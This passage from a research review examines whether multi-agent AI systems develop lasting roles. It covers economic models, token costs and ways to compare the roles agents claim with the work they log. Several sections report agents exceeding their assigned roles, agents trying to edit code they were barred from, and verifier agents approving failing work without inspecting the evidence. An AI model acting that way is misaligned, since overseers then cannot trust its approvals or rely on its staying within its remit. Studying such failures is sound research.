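- Each agent needs many solo runs. Mao and Perrault's 4 and 2 come without a spread or a number of episodes.

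The test measures how much an agent depends on the others, which is different from whether it has a role. Two people who can both cook and clean may still divide the housework. In the fundraiser, if A also writes to donors and updates the page when it works alone, then it didn't concentrate on posts in the group because it was unable to do the other tasks. If A still writes only posts when it works alone, the other agents did not produce its role.

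### Whether competition is enough

Mao and Perrault's agents shared a reward, but Li (2026) claims in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* that competition alone also produces specialists, without communication or a reward for being different. Li's eight learners are much simpler than neural networks. Each keeps estimates of how well five prediction methods work in each "regime", a type of condition such as a rising or a falling market. Each round has one regime. Every learner picks a method that looks good for that regime, and only the learner with the best result updates its estimates. The winner also raises its "affinity" for the regime. Li ran 30 trials of 500 rounds in each of six domains, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and air quality.

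In the proposed mechanism, a learner that wins a few early rounds in rising markets by luck learns which methods work there, so it wins there more often. The losers learn nothing from those rounds and fall further behind.

Li's specialization index is 0 when a learner's affinity is spread evenly over the regimes and 1 when all of it is on one. The average was 0.747, against 0.127 for learners that chose methods at random. With four regimes, 0.747 corresponds to about 93 percent of a learner's affinity on one regime and 0.127 to about 53 percent, if the rest is spread evenly. However, the main runs included a bonus that multiplied a learner's reward in its favorite regime, and without it the index was 0.329, or about 70 percent on one regime. Li calls the bonus an accelerant, but removing it lowered the index by more than half.

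The remaining 0.329 is real concentration, but it does not establish division of labor, because the index is calculated separately for each learner. Eight learners that all specialized in rising markets would each score 1. Li also reports that the populations used 87 percent of the available methods, which is better evidence of division of labor, though it concerns methods and not regimes.

The claim about competition also lacks its most important control, a population in which every learner updates after every round. Li lists the lack of a comparison with groups of learners that do not compete as a limitation. The 26.5 percent accuracy advantage over a population that always uses the single best method also needs a comparison with a single learner that switches methods. Every learner knows the current regime and keeps separate estimates for each one, so a single learner might have achieved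 much of this advantage.

Li's proof that two identical learners cannot be in equilibrium when learners outnumber regimes fails as written, because it relies on the false assumption that a regime becomes less crowded when a learner moves into it. Suppose eight learners are spread over four equally valuable regimes, two in each, so that each wins half the rounds in its regime. A learner that switched regimes would face two rivals and win only a third of the rounds, so no learner gains by moving. Competition can therefore stop all eight from crowding into one regime without giving each learner a different role.

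The worked example in the appendix gives further reason to doubt the data. Its rewards come from a fixed table of scores plus random noise, although Li presents the domains as real. The example also gives the same set of affinities an index of 0.518 in one place and 0.71 in another.

### Selection without weight updates

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) runs all agents in a group on the same frozen base model, so they differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a written condition for when to act, instructions for acting, a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money. At each step, the agents whose condition is met enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward for the result.

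Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor then bids 5, and the solution earns 10. The planner pays 3 to the house and receives 5 from the executor, so it gains 2. The executor pays 5 and receives 10, so it gains 5. Money flows back to agents whose early steps were useful, although only the final result earned a reward.

Agents also pay rent periodically, and the system deletes those that run out of money. It replaces them with varied copies of the richest agents or corrected versions of failed ones, and the language model writes the new prompts. Each newcomer bids slightly above the highest competing bid, so it wins its first auction and gets a trial.

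*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), the Harvard institute's own account, describes agents that estimate how well suited they are and bid accordingly. In the *Economy of Minds* paper, however, an agent judges only whether to enter the auction, and a rule sets its bid once. Qi and colleagues tried letting the language model choose bids and found that the fixed rule worked better. That is consistent with *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), in which language-model agents traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. These markets converged toward equilibrium more slowly than human markets, or not at all. The coordination in *Economy of Minds* therefore owes more to the designers' rules than to any bargaining skill the agents have.

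On competition mathematics, the group's accuracy rose from 15.9 to 57.0 percent at its best, above the 51.9 percent officially reported for a single agent on the same model, but its mean was 43.9 percent, below the single agent. Removing components from the system was more informative. On 20 financial research tasks, the full system averaged 52.5 percent, compared with 48.0 without the auction, 33.5 without copies of successful agents, and 26.0 without corrected versions of failed ones. One task is worth 5 points, so the auction contributed less than one task, while replacing agents mattered much more.

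The designers, not the market, created the roles. They started the mathematics group with planners, executors and verifiers, and gave each agent in the financial group one tool. Selection changed how many agents held each role and how detailed their prompts became. To test whether specialization would survive a more capable competitor, Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four financial tools. This agent multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single agent, while the specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each.

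Selection can also reduce specialization. On scientific questions, descendants of one executor took part in nine of the eleven successful episodes, and their prompts gradually gained the checks that verifiers had been doing. In some later episodes the verifiers no longer acted. The trend was inconsistent, and a ten-step chain with all five roles still appeared near the end of training.

### What agents with fixed weights are missing

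| Group | How results reach the agents | What changes and lasts | Agents that contribute little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and Perrault's players | Team score for each episode | The weights of each adapter | Stay, and keep training |
| Li's learners | Winning a round | The winner's estimates and affinity | Stay, but learn nothing |
| *Economy of Minds* | Rewards and payments | The set of prompts in the group | Go bankrupt and make way for new ones |
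| Deployed agents that only talk | Text about the outcome, if they read it | Notes, if they keep any | Stay, unless someone intervenes |

The fundraiser produces a total donated, but no algorithm uses that total to change A, B or C. An agent can read the total and reason about it, but it cannot tell from that number alone whose work raised the money. The fundraiser also happens only once, whereas OpenAI's hiders played about 25 million episodes before they built shelters. And no rule removes an agent whose posts raise nothing or copies one whose emails do well.

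Deployed agents can still start out slightly different, because their outputs are partly random and they may receive different inputs. But they lack the reward, weight updates and selection that turned small differences into lasting roles in the trained groups. Results from multi-agent reinforcement learning therefore don't by themselves justify expecting roles among agents with fixed weights. Researchers who report such roles have to identify something else that amplified the early differences, and the agents' notes and messages are the obvious candidates.

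Fixed weights can still contain habits from earlier training. If a developer trained the base model in teams with copies of itself, the model could have learned to divide work according to cues such as an agent's number. Agents built on it would probably divide the work from their first few steps, whereas roles that develop during a run should start out weak and grow stronger. A timestamped log of actions can help distinguish the two.

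## Why agents with fixed weights would gain from specializing

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* by crediting the division of labor with most of the growth in workers' productivity. He gave three reasons: workers get better at a task they repeat, they lose no time switching tasks, and they invent machines for work they know well. Later economists have also relied heavily on the benefits of practice, but practice does not change fixed weights. Copies of one base model could do each other's jobs equally well no matter how long they had worked, so it is unclear what they would gain from lasting roles.

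### Specialization without learning

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, worked out how far specialization should go among workers who start out identical. In Becker and Murphy's model, a product requires a long series of tasks, which a team of n workers divides equally. Each worker spends some time learning its tasks and the rest doing them, so a worker with fewer tasks can learn each one more thoroughly. Output per worker is

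B = A H^γ n^θ

where H is general knowledge, A and γ are constants, and θ measures how strongly time spent learning a task raises productivity at it. If θ is 0.5, each member of a team of four produces twice as much as a worker who does everything alone, because 4^0.5 = 2.

The coordination cost per worker, C(n), rises with team size because members shirk, hold out for larger shares and misunderstand one another. Suppose a lone worker produces 1, θ is 0.5, and each additional member lowers everyone's output by 0.25. Net output per worker, B − C, is then √n − 0.25(n − 1). This is 1 for a lone worker, 1.25 for a team of four and 1 for a team of nine, so four is the best size even if more workers are available. Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialization, while Becker and Murphy argue that coordination costs often matter more. For instance, most pediatricians do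 not specialize in particular diseases, because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to see several specialists.

For agents with fixed weights, θ is zero. Output per agent is then the same at any team size, while C rises with team size, so the best team has one member. Becker and Murphy mention this case, noting that working alone is efficient if B does not depend on n.

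But B includes only what a worker gains by learning. Smith's point about the time lost in changing tasks still applies, because an agent that starts a new job has to read the material for it. Reading uses tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes and developers pay for.

### What it costs to change jobs

Suppose four agents maintain a program with four modules and have 20 tasks to do, five in each module. Before working on a module, an agent must read it, which uses 30,000 tokens, and each task uses another 10,000.

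| Arrangement | Module readings | Tokens per agent | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists that keep their context | 4 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Four generalists that keep their context and each work in all four modules | 16 | 170,000 | 680,000 |
| Four agents of either type whose context the harness wipes after every task | 20 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| One agent that does everything and keeps its context | 4 | 320,000 | 320,000 |

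The specialists save 360,000 tokens over the generalists because they read modules 12 fewer times. The saving depends on how many tokens it takes to read a module, and the difficulty of the tasks doesn't affect it. If a module took only 1,000 tokens to read, the specialists would use 204,000 tokens and the generalists 216,000, and the choice would hardly matter. If the harness wipes the context after every task, specialists have to reread their own module each time and the gain disappears.

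A single agent processes 320,000 tokens, the same total as four specialists processing 80,000 each, so specialization only avoids waste that comes from having several agents. The specialists work in parallel, so at the same processing rate they finish in a quarter of the time. The single agent also needs a context large enough for everything it has read and done.

These totals count each token once, although the harness has to send the context again with every call to the model. If it does so once per task, a specialist's five tasks use 40,000, 50,000, 60,000, 70,000 and 80,000 tokens, and the four specialists together use 1.2 million. At full price, wiping the context after every task would be cheaper, because it would use only 800,000. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which restores some or all of the advantage of specializing, so evidence that roles saved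 money has to come from the actual bill.

Saved notes can replace much of the rereading. Suppose the first agent to read a module writes a 3,000-token summary that is good enough for later tasks. Not counting the tokens used to write the summaries, the group uses 40,000 tokens for the first task in each module and 13,000 for each of the other 16, or 368,000 in total. If all the agents can read the summaries, this total is the same whoever does which task, so specializing saves nothing. Specializing does save tokens if each agent can read only its own notes, and those notes can also keep an agent in its role, as a later section describes.

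### Accounts, duplicated work and different models

An account can give one agent a lasting advantage in the same way. If only B can log in to the email service, B should write the emails, but that reason disappears if the designer gives A and C the password. Context, notes and accounts all favor specialists only while sending the work to the agent that has them takes fewer resources than sharing them with the others.

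The same comparison shows how much a group risks by depending on one agent. If the specialist for one module fails, a copy can replace it after reading the module, which takes 30,000 tokens, whereas a firm that loses its only expert loses years of practice. But if only B has the email password and B fails, the copy cannot send any email.

Specialists can also become bottlenecks. If all 20 tasks fell in one module, its specialist would process 230,000 tokens while the other three agents waited. Four generalists would process 320,000 tokens in total but only 80,000 each, so they would finish in about a third of the time. Fixed roles therefore suit a steady mix of work better than one that changes suddenly.

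Agents with separate jobs are less likely to duplicate each other's work. But a shared task list, where agents mark what they are doing, also prevents duplication, and it creates no lasting roles. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, describes an experiment by Carlini in which sixteen agents used such a list. They stopped gaining from parallel work when they all ran into the same large bug. Task lists and roles can distribute only work that comes in separate pieces.

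When agents run on different base models, specialization can increase their output even if they can share context, notes and accounts without overhead. Suppose that in an hour model X can write 6 posts or 6 emails, and model Y can write 2 posts or 4 emails. If each splits its hour equally, they produce 4 posts and 5 emails. If Y writes only emails and X writes one email and then posts, they produce 5 posts and 5 emails. X is better at both jobs, but Y is less far behind at emails, so economists would say Y has a comparative advantage in emails. Becker and Murphy leave out such inborn differences because they think differences produced by specialization matter far more among people. Among agents with fixed weights, the inborn differences are likely to matter more.

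### When the work cannot proceed in parallel

Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, propose that specialists do better when something in the task stops agents from working side by side. They adapt Amdahl's Law, a formula for how much faster a computer becomes with more processors when part of the job has to run in sequence. Let f(i) be the fraction of the total time that step i takes, and B_i the number of agents that can do that step at once. Adding an Nth agent speeds up the step by a factor of

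s_i = min(N, B_i) / min(N − 1, B_i)

and the whole task by

S = 1 / Σ (f(i) / s_i)

Suppose two cooks make soup in a kitchen with one pot, and the steps that need the pot take 40 percent of the time one cook would need to make a soup alone. Both cooks can work on the other steps at the same time, so the speedup from adding the second cook is S = 1 / (0.6/2 + 0.4/1) = 1.43. With a second pot, S is 2. When S is low, a second cook who makes whole soups spends much of the time waiting for the pot and would do better to take over a different part of the job.

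To test this, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks in Overcooked, the cooking game Mao and Perrault also used. They scored specialization from 0, when both cooks perform the same mix of actions, to 1, when they have no actions in common. Across 3,200 kitchen and recipe combinations, the correlation between S and specialization was −0.486, which is moderate and in the expected direction. A classifier based on S distinguished specialist from generalist pairs with 74.2 percent accuracy, no better than always answering "specialist", because 74.9 percent were specialists.

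A second experiment used kitchens of the same small size and had clearer results. The correlation was −0.667 and the accuracy 90.9 percent, although only 58 percent of the pairs were specialists. The accuracy figure is less precise than it looks, because a test set of 11 cases with one error would produce exactly the reported scores. The correlation is better evidence that bottlenecks encourage specialization.

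In a third experiment, the agents specialized more when the game had more possible situations. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the whole job, since agents in larger games tended to specialize even where generalists would in theory have been faster. Agents with fixed weights do not learn in this way, so this is not a reason for them to specialize.

The formula also assumes that agents are equally capable and that switching between steps and coordinating take no extra work. For the four modules, it would predict no bottleneck and favor generalists, although specialists that keep their context use less than half as many tokens as generalists. For agents that have to read before they work, the formula would need a term for the extra work of switching. It is better suited to bottlenecks such as a file that only one agent can edit at a time. *Avalon-M1* cites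 advice from OpenAI that recommends several agents for independent work and warns against them when they must often write to shared state.

### The maximum heterogeneity claim

In *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026) argue much more broadly that any system of agents that optimizes its joint output, whether an ecosystem, brain, economy or computer, will become increasingly heterogeneous, up to a limit set by the demands on it. By heterogeneity they mean that the agents have different skills, whatever base model they run on.

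Their model arranges all possible skills around a circle. Each agent has a bell-shaped skill curve centered on what it does best, and a wider curve means broader skills. The area under every curve is 1, so an agent with broader skills is weaker at its best one. The group's production is the sum of its members' curves, scaled according to their connections and the available resources. Demand is another curve on the same circle. The loss counts only the places where production falls short of demand, and an optimizer adjusts all the agents' centers and widths together to reduce the loss.

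In one experiment, eight agents had to meet a demand with two peaks. When the agents were isolated, they became similar generalists, with a heterogeneity of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 7. Heterogeneity rose to 0.97 when they worked in pairs and 1.46 when all eight were connected, and the loss fell by nearly four orders of magnitude. Part of this result is built into the model, because the loss measures each isolated agent against the whole demand, so each one has to cover both peaks.

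Agents do not always gain from specializing. Artis and colleagues find that when resources are plentiful, a group of similar agents can meet demand as well as specialists can. When demand is spread evenly over all skills, a group of generalists is enough. In an experiment with two clusters of three agents, a moderate communication cost made the agents within each cluster nearly identical, and a cost about a hundred times higher made all six alike. These results agree with Becker and Murphy's view that coordination costs limit specialization.

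The model's assumptions about skill also do not fit copies of one base model. An agent that reads about one module does not become worse at the others, except perhaps because its context fills up, so it has no fixed total of skill to divide. In the model, the optimizer can also move each agent's center, but the copies' weights are fixed. Artis and colleagues argue that even a model able to learn anything would have specialties, because any system with limited resources does some things more efficiently than others. That is plausible for a base model, but all its copies have the same strengths.

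In the experiment closest to a group of copies, which was about computer hardware, a strong penalty held six agents near the same center. They scored 0.69 for performance, compared with 0.99 when they could move freely and 0.94 when the penalty held them at different, well-chosen centers. This result supports combining different base models, but gives little reason to expect copies of one model to divide the work.

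### Whether any agent has a reason to specialize

Even when specialization would help a group, something has to lead its members to specialize. Each of these theories includes something that does. Becker and Murphy assume that teams are efficient, which they consider a good approximation in competitive markets. Mieczkowski and colleagues train their agents with rewards. Artis and colleagues rely on the optimizer, and argue that many local interactions can have a similar effect. Deployed agents with fixed weights have none of these unless a designer provides them.

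Suppose A has just finished a task in the first module. Another task there would take 10,000 tokens, and one in an unfamiliar module would take 40,000. The group uses fewer tokens if A stays, but the cost appears on the developer's bill, and A may never see it. A prompt that mentions a token budget would give A a reason to stay. A might also stay because its context is full of text about the first module. The log would look the same in both cases, so a pattern that saves tokens is not evidence that an agent was trying to save them.

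The agents must also decide who takes which module. If each of the four agents picks a module at random, only 24 of the 256 equally likely outcomes (9 percent) cover all four modules. To do better, the agents need to exchange messages, choose in a set order, or use a shared list.

*Avalon-M1* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which copies of one model, with fixed weights and only messaging tools, organized themselves. On tasks in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, about a dozen agents became sub-leads between the lead agent and the rest. On a knowledge-base task, the same model kept a flat organization. This suggests organization can depend on the task without any change in the weights. But the account doesn't measure whether the hierarchy saved time or tokens. Supervising others is also different from specializing in one part of the work.

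### The case for remaining generalists

Copies of one model can arguably do best without roles. They start out equally capable and can read each other's notes, so they can soon share any advantage one of them gains. A group of generalists can also move to wherever the work is and keep working when one member fails. If there is no time pressure, a single agent uses as few tokens as four specialists and exchanges no messages.

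Some experiments support this view. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents did better than groups with the same budget of thinking tokens on questions whose answers require several linked facts. One of the group designs used workers with specialized roles. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that giving GPT-4o-mini a professional title did not improve its results on data analysis, and that more specific help was useful only when it included a procedure to follow.

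The argument overlooks the tokens it takes to copy an advantage. In the module example, an agent that needs another's knowledge has to read the 30,000-token module, which is the reading that specialists avoid. Two copies are also no longer equally ready for the next task once one of them has a module in its context. The comparison with a single agent leaves out deadlines too. When four agents have to work at once, four generalists that each read everything use more tokens than four specialists.

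Specialists may also do better work. *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026) compared a single Claude agent with a set of specialists on the analysis of 19 European property companies. On three numerical tasks, the specialists gave 54 correct answers out of 57 (94.7 percent), and the single agent gave 45 (78.9 percent). On the two tasks that required reconciling several kinds of evidence, accuracy changed by about 5 points, or roughly one company, rising on one task and falling on the other. The designers assigned the roles and compared the specialists with one agent rather than a group of generalists, so the study supports narrow instructions more directly than division of labor. The next section covers evidence on roles that agents choose for themselves.

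Whether a particular group gains from specializing therefore depends on how it works. Specializing makes sense if reading the background for a task takes many more tokens than doing it, the agents keep what they have read, and the work has to proceed in parallel. If the harness wipes the context after every task, and the agents have the same notes, accounts and base model, they do better as generalists unless a bottleneck or narrower instructions favor specialists. Lasting roles in such a group probably have a cause other than efficiency.

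## Comparing the roles agents claim with the work they do

Agent A from the fundraiser may announce itself in the group chat as the social media lead, copy the title into its notes and use it to sign its final report. All three are the agent's own claims, so checking them means counting each agent's actions in the log and comparing the counts with the titles. Project Sid largely skipped this step, using GPT-4o to infer agents' roles from their goals.

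### Building the record of actions

Each row of the record should hold the time, the agent, the action, the thing it acted on, the result, and any title the agent claimed at that moment. Before counting actions, a researcher has to choose a unit of action, a set of task categories, the coders who will apply them, and a time window, and each choice can affect whether roles appear in the results.

Suppose agents B and C each write one post and make one edit to the donation page. Each job takes 10 tool calls, except C's edit, which takes 90 because the page editor keeps failing. Measured by tool calls, C spends 90 percent of its effort on the page and B spends 50 percent, so C looks like a page specialist even though both finished the same work. But if only finished work is counted, an agent that only checks other agents' drafts would seem idle. Messages are the easiest unit to collect but the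 weakest evidence, since many only announce work or comment on it.

If posts and emails both count as "outreach", an agent that writes posts and one that writes emails appear to do the same job. Splitting posts into "posts on Reddit" and "posts on X" can make two agents with the same job look like specialists. If researchers take their categories from the agents' own titles, those titles also shape the result. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) took a useful precaution, though it studied errors rather than jobs. It had three annotators describe 200 failed runs in their own words before they saw the list of categories, then checked how many of the descriptions the list covered.

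The coders, whether people or a language model, should not see the agents' names or titles. A coder who knows that B is "donor relations" will tend to file an ambiguous message under donor work, which makes B's title look accurate. Random coding errors instead make the agents look more alike than they are. Coding by a language model still depends on judgment. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave several judge models the same inputs and definitions of failure, and they still disagreed about the detailed causes.

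Researchers usually report agreement between coders as kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one task dominates. If two coders each label 90 percent of actions as posts, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, so an observed agreement of 85 percent gives a κ of only 0.17.

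Agreement also depends on what people are coding. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience reached a κ of 0.62 on the main category of a failure and 0.81 on the type of step where it occurred. All three picked the same step in 73.88 percent of cases. A report on roles therefore needs a κ for its own job categories, calculated before the coders confer. The experts in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) settled their uncertain labels by discussion, which probably improves the labels but doesn't measure how easily two people working separately would arrive at them.

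The choice of time window can also make agents look specialized. If A, B and C rotate through the three jobs, switching every morning, each looks like a perfect specialist on any given day and a generalist over the week. Very short windows make every agent look like a specialist, because an agent that takes only one action in a window works on only one task. It helps to try several window lengths and check whether an agent's main task in one window predicts its main task in the next.

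### A worked table of declared and enacted roles

Suppose the coders have sorted 200 tool calls from the fundraiser, and each agent claimed the same title all week. The confusion table below has a row for each declared role and a column for each kind of work. Calls that match the agent's title are in bold.

| Agent and declared role | Posts | Emails | Page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, social media lead | **60** | 10 | 30 | 100 |
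| B, donor relations | 25 | **20** | 15 | 60 |
| C, page manager | 15 | 5 | **20** | 40 |
| All agents | 100 | 35 | 65 | 200 |

The bold cells add up to 100 of 200 calls, so 50 percent of calls match the agent's declared role. Some calls would match by chance even if titles had no bearing on the work. In that case, each agent would divide its calls as the whole group does, with 50 percent on posts, 17.5 percent on emails and 32.5 percent on the page. A would then make 50 matching calls, B 10.5 and C 13, which is 37 percent of the total. Kappa is therefore (0.50 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.21, so the titles predict the work only a little better than chance.

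B has the email role in the sense used here, even though it made more posts than emails. It spent a third of its calls on emails, against 10 percent for A and 12.5 percent for C, and it sent most of the group's emails. C's calls show why we need to compare both the share of an agent's own calls and its share of the group's calls. C devoted half its calls to the page, a larger share than any other agent, but A made more page calls because it made more calls overall.

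How the researcher counts actions outside the three jobs can change the result as much as any other choice. If the log also contained 150 chat messages and the researcher counted them as mismatches, the match would fall from 50 to 29 percent. A separate table for each day would show whether the match lasts.

### How closely agents keep to assigned roles

Many systems assign roles in their prompts, so the role an agent declares is the one it was given. Measurements of these systems show that an agent's work may match its role only loosely, even when the instructions are explicit.

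*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. One type, "disobey role specification", accounted for only 1.5 percent of failures. In these cases an agent does not keep to the responsibilities and constraints of its role and may end up behaving like another agent. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action accounted for 13.2 percent, and these are closer to the problem of an agent that claims one job and does another. Human coders agreed well on the types (κ = 0.88), and a language model reached 0.77.

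Other researchers report much higher rates. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define "role overstepping" as behavior that falls under the responsibilities in another role's instructions. They studied ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents with titles such as CEO and programmer develop software together. At least one agent overstepped in 42.67 percent of ChatDev tasks and 25.33 percent of MetaGPT tasks. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for ChatDev of 46.4 percent with one small base model and 43.4 percent with another.

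These figures are compatible with 1.5 percent because they measure different things. Cemri and colleagues' figure is a share of all failures, so it excludes runs where an agent overstepped but nothing went wrong. The other figures come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, and at least in Yang and colleagues' study, a task counts if any agent oversteps even once. If six agents each overstepped independently in 9 percent of tasks, the rate would be 43 percent.

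Overstepping is also concentrated in a few jobs. In 2,000 ChatDev tasks, the CEO overstepped in 35.7 percent, the chief product officer in 31.9 percent and the code reviewer in 18.5 percent, but the programmer in only 1.4 percent. Almost anything a programmer writes is in role because its job is to produce code, whereas a reviewer who is supposed to comment can easily write the corrected code as well. Yang and colleagues counted an agent as overstepping if it did another role's work, but not if it only suggested that work. Their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with manual labels in 96 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the role, in a sample of 100.

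Tasks with overstepping had quality scores 20.75 percent lower, though task difficulty could cause both overstepping and low quality. Yang and colleagues ran a better test by adjusting the model's internal activations while it wrote, which cut the overstepping rate in ChatDev from 42.67 to 7.75 percent and raised quality from 0.755 to 0.838. Applying the adjustment constantly cut the rate further, to 5.92 percent, but raised quality only to 0.821, because the adjustment sometimes spoiled the output of agents that were already in role.

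Zhou and colleagues also built a version of the confusion table that needs no coders. Each cell holds the similarity between one agent's recorded text and one role description, and a softmax function converts each row into shares that add up to 1. If every agent's text resembled only its own description, the table would be the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The role clarity score is 1 / (1 + ‖M‖), where M is the table minus I and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries.

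The score that indicates no distinction between roles depends on the number of agents. If the text of all n agents resembles every description equally, ‖M‖ is √(n − 1), so the score is 0.5 for two agents and 0.31 for six. The scores before fine-tuning were 0.533 and 0.501, which could mean no distinction or a moderate one, depending on how many agents the table covers. Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar work, because an agent can score well by using language like its role description. After fine-tuning toward this measure, one model's score rose to 0.910, but its task success rose only from 0.677 to 0.691. Yang and colleagues use the name "role clarity score" for just the similarity between an agent's text and its own description, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

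In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified agents' roles from what they tried to do. A Planner reads the full requirements, an Executor edits the files, and a Verifier approves or rejects the result. In one version only the prompts separated the roles, and in another the operating system blocked each agent from the others' work. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times when the system blocked them. Pass rates were statistically indistinguishable, so they would not have revealed this difference. Executors, however, did more of the Planner's job when the system enforced the roles, with 416 recorded cases of planning compared with 261, probably because they could no longer read the full requirements.

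An agent can also stay in its role and do the job badly. When Kim and colleagues' Verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49.4 percent of the time, and some approved it without inspecting any evidence. A confusion table would record those approvals as matches. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tests whether a senior agent still carries out its duties when the reports it receives from its subordinates are changed. Across eight models and more than 12,000 episodes, senior agents adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9 percent of rulings. But they followed a majority of generic reviews in up to 71 percent of decisions, and up to 65 percent of the claims they cited left out limitations that witnesses had stated.

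A team's measured advantage can even come from the choice of which actions count as work. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyzed TeamBench's published runs, in which teams passed 35.4 percent of tasks and single agents with full information passed 15.9 percent. Most of the gap arose because single agents often failed to write the Verifier's sign-off file. When runs that lacked only the sign-off counted as passes, teams passed 36.0 percent and single agents 31.1 percent, and the difference was not significant.

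### Self-chosen roles in Dochkina's experiments

In Victoria Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (March 2026), agents mostly chose their own roles. The study covers eight base models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The synthetic tasks ranged from a simple security review to executive disputes with no single correct answer. Dochkina compared four protocols, which differ in what an agent knows when it takes a role. The pilot scores are for eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini on tasks from the two hardest levels.

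| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What the choice can take into account | Model calls for N agents | Pilot quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everybody | The task | N + 1 | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | N | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 2N | 0.510 |
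| Shared | All agents at the same moment | Roles from previous tasks | N | 0.503 |

Sequential also beat Coordinator in groups of 16 agents, by 0.875 to 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12 percent with each of two other models. A language-model judge gave each answer 1 to 4 points for accuracy, completeness, coherence and actionability, and the quality score is the total divided by 16. In the pilot, Sequential therefore scored about 11.6 points to Shared's 8.0. Dochkina calls this a 44 percent advantage, but the lowest possible total is 4 points, and if the scale started at zero the same gap would be 87 percent. She acknowledges that such judges may give wordy answers higher scores, which could favor a protocol where later agents add to finished work.

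Sequential's results could arise without lasting roles. The agents were copies of one model given different text, and the fifth agent had read four contributions that the first had not. It may have chosen a different job only because of its place in the order. Shuffling the order from task to task would test this, because jobs that depend on position would stay with the positions rather than the agents. The study also did not test a single agent working alone, such as one revising its own answer 16 times, so the gain could come from repeated revision.

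The 5,006 role names from eight agents are what the agents called themselves, and counting names treats "security analyst" and "security reviewer" as two roles. In the most detailed example, 16 agents working on 10 tasks used 115 different names in at most 160 choices. These agents might even have kept stable roles while changing names. The first agent in the order never had earlier contributions to read and the last always had 15, so the first may always have framed the problem and the last may always have checked the answer.

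Dochkina cites a Role Stability Index as evidence that agents do not settle into roles, but she gives no formula for it. She says it approaches zero when agents choose their own roles. In a separate experiment, where agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks according to competence, it was 0.750 for four agents and 0.906 for 64, which she interprets as stronger specialization in larger groups. Those values equal 3/4 and 58/64, and they match the shares of unique roles she gives elsewhere for groups of those sizes, 75 and 91 percent. The index may therefore be the number of different roles divided by the number of agents. If so, it measures how varied the roles are, not whether agents keep them, and the entropy that Altera calculated for Project Sid also measures only variety.

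Measuring stability requires tracking each agent over time. One option is to find the share of pairs of consecutive tasks on which an agent does the same kind of work, then average over agents. Sixteen agents on 10 tasks would give 144 pairs. With four equally common kinds of work, chance alone would produce a stability of 25 percent.

Abstention is better evidence than the role names because it is observable behavior. In the Sequential protocol, agents could decline to take part, and with 256 agents about 45 percent were idle. However, agents later in the order read more finished contributions and have less to add, so they should abstain more often whether or not they can judge their own competence. The paper also links voluntary abstention to higher quality, but the two scores it compares, 0.875 and 0.767, are the averages for the Sequential and Coordinator protocols, so the comparison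 does not isolate the effect of abstention.

The evidence is also thin for Dochkina's conclusion that only models above some capability threshold benefit from autonomy. With fixed roles, Claude and the open model GLM-5 both scored 0.574. When eight agents chose their roles freely, Claude scored 0.594, a gain of a third of a point out of 16, and GLM-5 scored 0.519. Two models are too few to locate a threshold, and GLM-5 did better with self-chosen roles when it worked in the Sequential protocol, so its problem may have been the free-form protocol rather than the freedom to choose a role.

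Several other statements in the paper are inconsistent.

| Subject | One statement | Another statement |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the study | 25,000 task runs over 20,810 configurations | The three series add up to 20,810 tasks |
| Voluntary abstention in Sequential | 38 of 60 idle agents, or 63 percent | 38 percent |
| Abstention by weaker models | Excessive | 0.8 percent for GLM-5, against 8.6 percent for Claude |
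| GLM-5 | One of three strong models | Below the capability threshold |
| Effect of choosing a better model | About 14 percent, from Claude against GLM-5 | 0.875 against 0.800, or 9 percent |
| The judge | Always separate from the agents' model | GPT-4o in both jobs in the first series, and apparently GPT-5.4 in the third |

The overlap between judge and agent models does not affect the protocol scores above, because the agents that produced those scores ran on models that never served as judges. The conflicting accounts of abstention and GLM-5 matter more, because the claim about capability depends on both.

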